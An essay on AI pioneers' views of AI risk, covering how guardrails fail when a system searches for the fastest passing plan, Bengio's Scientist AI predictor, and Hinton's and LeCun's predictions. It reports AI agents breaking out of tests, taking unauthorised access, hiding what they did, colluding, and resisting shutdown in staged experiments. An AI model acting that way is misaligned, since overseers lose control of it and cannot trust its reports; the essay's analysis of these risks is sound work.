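The guardrail is only as reliable as the predictions it checks, and searching for the best plan makes this problem worse. Suppose 10,000 plans would injure someone but reach the objective faster than any safe plan. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one dangerous plan in 1,000, about ten of them will pass. The system selects the fastest plan that passes, so it will choose one of these ten, and the guardrail will fail almost every time on this task despite catching 99.9% of dangerous plans.

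LeCun left Meta to pursue world models at a new company, AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026), which has raised over $1 billion (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). The best demonstration of his approach, V-JEPA 2, dates from June 2025, when he was still at Meta. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, picking up objects and putting them down by planning towards a picture of the desired result.

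This was an impressive test of planning, but it provides little evidence about guardrails. AMI Labs itself has shown less. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May supported the approach in theory but found current models brittle. In September, an AMI vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

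### Bengio's predictor without goals

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio blames the agents' misbehaviour on how companies train them. The models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, so they pick up patterns that carry those goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards actions for their results. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them though nobody asked it to. Bengio considers this outcome avoidable. Early research supports only the general point that networks learn whatever their examples contain, and the rest of Bengio's argument concerns modern training.

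His alternative, Scientist AI, is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe two main differences between this predictor and a language model. First, its training data distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The predictor has to explain why people make a claim, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true. If many people write that a medicine works, its explanations should cover both the medicine's effects and who paid for the advertising.

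Second, developers never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, a predictor could become more accurate by forecasting a bank run and thereby causing one. To avoid encouraging this, developers train it on a fixed dataset and do not use the later effects of its answers to choose between versions. They add new observations only in a separate training run.

A separate program withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds from giving no answer. If the limit is a tenfold rise, for example, the program withholds an answer that raises the odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

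Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training has favoured any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is 100 million, the limit is 10%, which is too high to be reassuring.

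Under the theorem, the question therefore becomes how large R and C are. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgments that fit together. If a plan needs 20 such errors, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the probability is 10⁻²⁰. But neural networks share weights between judgments, so one fault could cause all 20 errors. The theorem accounts for such faults through the values of R and C, so someone still has to show that both are small for a real network, and the paper offers only arguments for this, without measurements.

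The paper also explicitly leaves out, among other things, misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents built on the predictor. It sets requirements for separating claims from facts but does not provide a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that some of this will pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according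 to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an essay in favour of the project. These products would first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems and block harmful actions.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, mentions critics who think the approach would be less sound in practice or would arrive too late to matter. The second criticism is hard for Bengio to answer because LawZero has to catch up with companies that spend far more. Using the predictor to monitor other models would reduce the problem, because a monitor does not have to do everything the monitored model can. It would still need to recognise harm in a more capable model's plans.

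### Were all of Hinton's predictions wrong?

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said on a New York Times podcast that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply the following month. Hinton said he had not predicted anything specific but was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He also said "it's all happened" of rogue agents that learn to talk to one another, an idea people had dismissed as science fiction a few years earlier.

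Some predictions by Hinton and LeCun are specific enough to check:

| Prediction | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton: deep learning will be better than radiologists within five years | 2016 | Wrong |
| Hinton: smart agents will quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control | August 2025 | Partly right |
| LeCun: no model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | January 2022 | Wrong |
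| LeCun: AI will not reach human intelligence within five years | April 2026 | Open until 2031 |

Hinton made the radiology forecast at a conference in Toronto and added that people should stop training radiologists. By 2021 some systems could match radiologists on narrow tasks such as reading mammograms, but hospitals still needed radiologists. Hinton later conceded that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing. This example supports Huang's view.

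Hinton predicted that AI agents would develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. Less than a year later, agents broke out of their tests, gained access that nobody had given them and hid what they were doing. They mostly did this to succeed at a task, so the incidents are better evidence that agents seek control than that they try to stay alive. Evidence that models try to avoid being shut down comes largely from staged experiments.

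LeCun predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this fact from text. Within about a year, chatbots could answer the question correctly. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun now recalls that he worked for at least ten years on systems that learn by predicting video, and that he did not expect the same kind of learning to succeed mainly with text.

LeCun's latest forecast is harder to judge because its deadline has not passed. He also called language models essentially a dead end, which fits poorly with the rapid growth in AI time horizons that METR has measured. He could still be right that robots need another approach.

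Four predictions are too few to rank the two men, and only the one about subgoals concerns control. Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate cannot be checked this way, because it leaves an 80% to 90% chance that humanity survives, so survival would not prove it wrong. Huang has a stronger objection, which is that the number is not based on any calculation or record of similar cases. The bus comparison does not answer this objection, because it assumes the passenger already has good reason to believe the 10%.

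### What building networks does not teach

The pioneers know a great deal about how networks learn, and their judgment of learning methods has been good. Hinton and LeCun kept working on backpropagation when Minsky dismissed it. They are therefore worth listening to when they explain why a model generalises as it does or why a training method may fail.

The pioneers have been less good at foreseeing how capable their methods would become and how soon. Hinton admitted in November 2026 that superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people, was closer than he had ever believed. Bengio wrote in an open letter to fellow researchers that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, which he called motivated reasoning (*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, 2026). Knowing a technology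 well does not protect experts from motivated reasoning, and they can have stronger motives to believe that the technology is harmless.

Running AI systems in a company requires different knowledge from neural-network research. Knowing how backpropagation works would not have helped OpenAI's staff notice sooner that their agents were colluding. Security engineers and accident investigators know more about barriers, alarms and how people overlook them.

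The same is true of laws and institutions. Hinton wants governments to require independent testing, and says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In October, he, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. These proposals may be sensible, but people who study treaties and regulators are better placed to judge whether such a body could inspect an unwilling company.

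Nobody has controlled a system more capable than people in every way, so Hinton and LeCun both rely on comparisons. Hinton compares human supervisors to a five-year-old child supervising a very tough adult. LeCun compares them to a professor with brilliant doctoral students, and expects that even if AI systems become better than people at research, "we will still be their boss".

Both comparisons leave out important differences. A five-year-old did not design the adult and cannot test a copy of him a thousand times. A professor's students want a degree, have to obey the law and usually share the professor's aims. LeCun also points out that doctoral students are supposed to become independent eventually. Neither comparison draws on research into neural networks, so the men's scientific prizes do not make either more convincing.

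### What outsiders can do when experts disagree

One obvious way to handle the disagreement is to average the experts' estimates. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 15%, another puts it at 0.01%, and we have no reason to trust either more than the other. The simple average is about 7.5%. It would still be 7.5% if the second expert had said zero, so a confident sceptic can at most halve the first expert's estimate. By this reasoning, the experts' disagreement doesn't justify ignoring the risk.

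But the result depends on the method. We could instead average on a scale of odds, by multiplying the two experts' odds and taking the square root:

√(0.15/0.85 × 0.0001/0.9999) ≈ 0.0042

This gives a risk of about 0.4%, some 18 times lower. A single high estimate can raise the ordinary average a lot, while a single extremely low one can greatly lower the result of the other method. Neither method shows whether the experts had good reasons for their estimates.

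Points of agreement among people with different outlooks are a more useful guide. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all believe that current training methods do not make language models reliably safe. LeCun's agreement is especially informative because he does not share the others' fear of an AI takeover. At Brown, he warned that almost no current agents can predict the results of their actions and that this "might be dangerous". Even Huang said in the September interview that AI laboratories should not release systems they cannot control.

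Their agreement is not fully independent evidence, though. LeCun and Bengio lead organisations raising money to replace or monitor language models, so they benefit if people distrust current methods. Nvidia's sales depend on companies continuing to build large models, which gave Huang a reason to play down the danger.

Bengio's statements also show why an expert's general mood is a poor guide. In January 2026 he was more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). By September he was warning that humanity was "losing control" of AI (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*). The two statements are compatible if he was hopeful about his own method and alarmed by what companies were doing in the meantime. Someone who heard only one would misunderstand his view.

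Outsiders can learn more by asking which premise the experts disagree on and how to test it. Experiments can test whether a predictor develops goals that nobody rewarded, or whether a planning system finds the gaps in its guardrails. But experiments with present systems cannot settle whether people could remain in charge of machines far more capable than themselves, and the pioneers are not much better placed than anyone else to answer that question.
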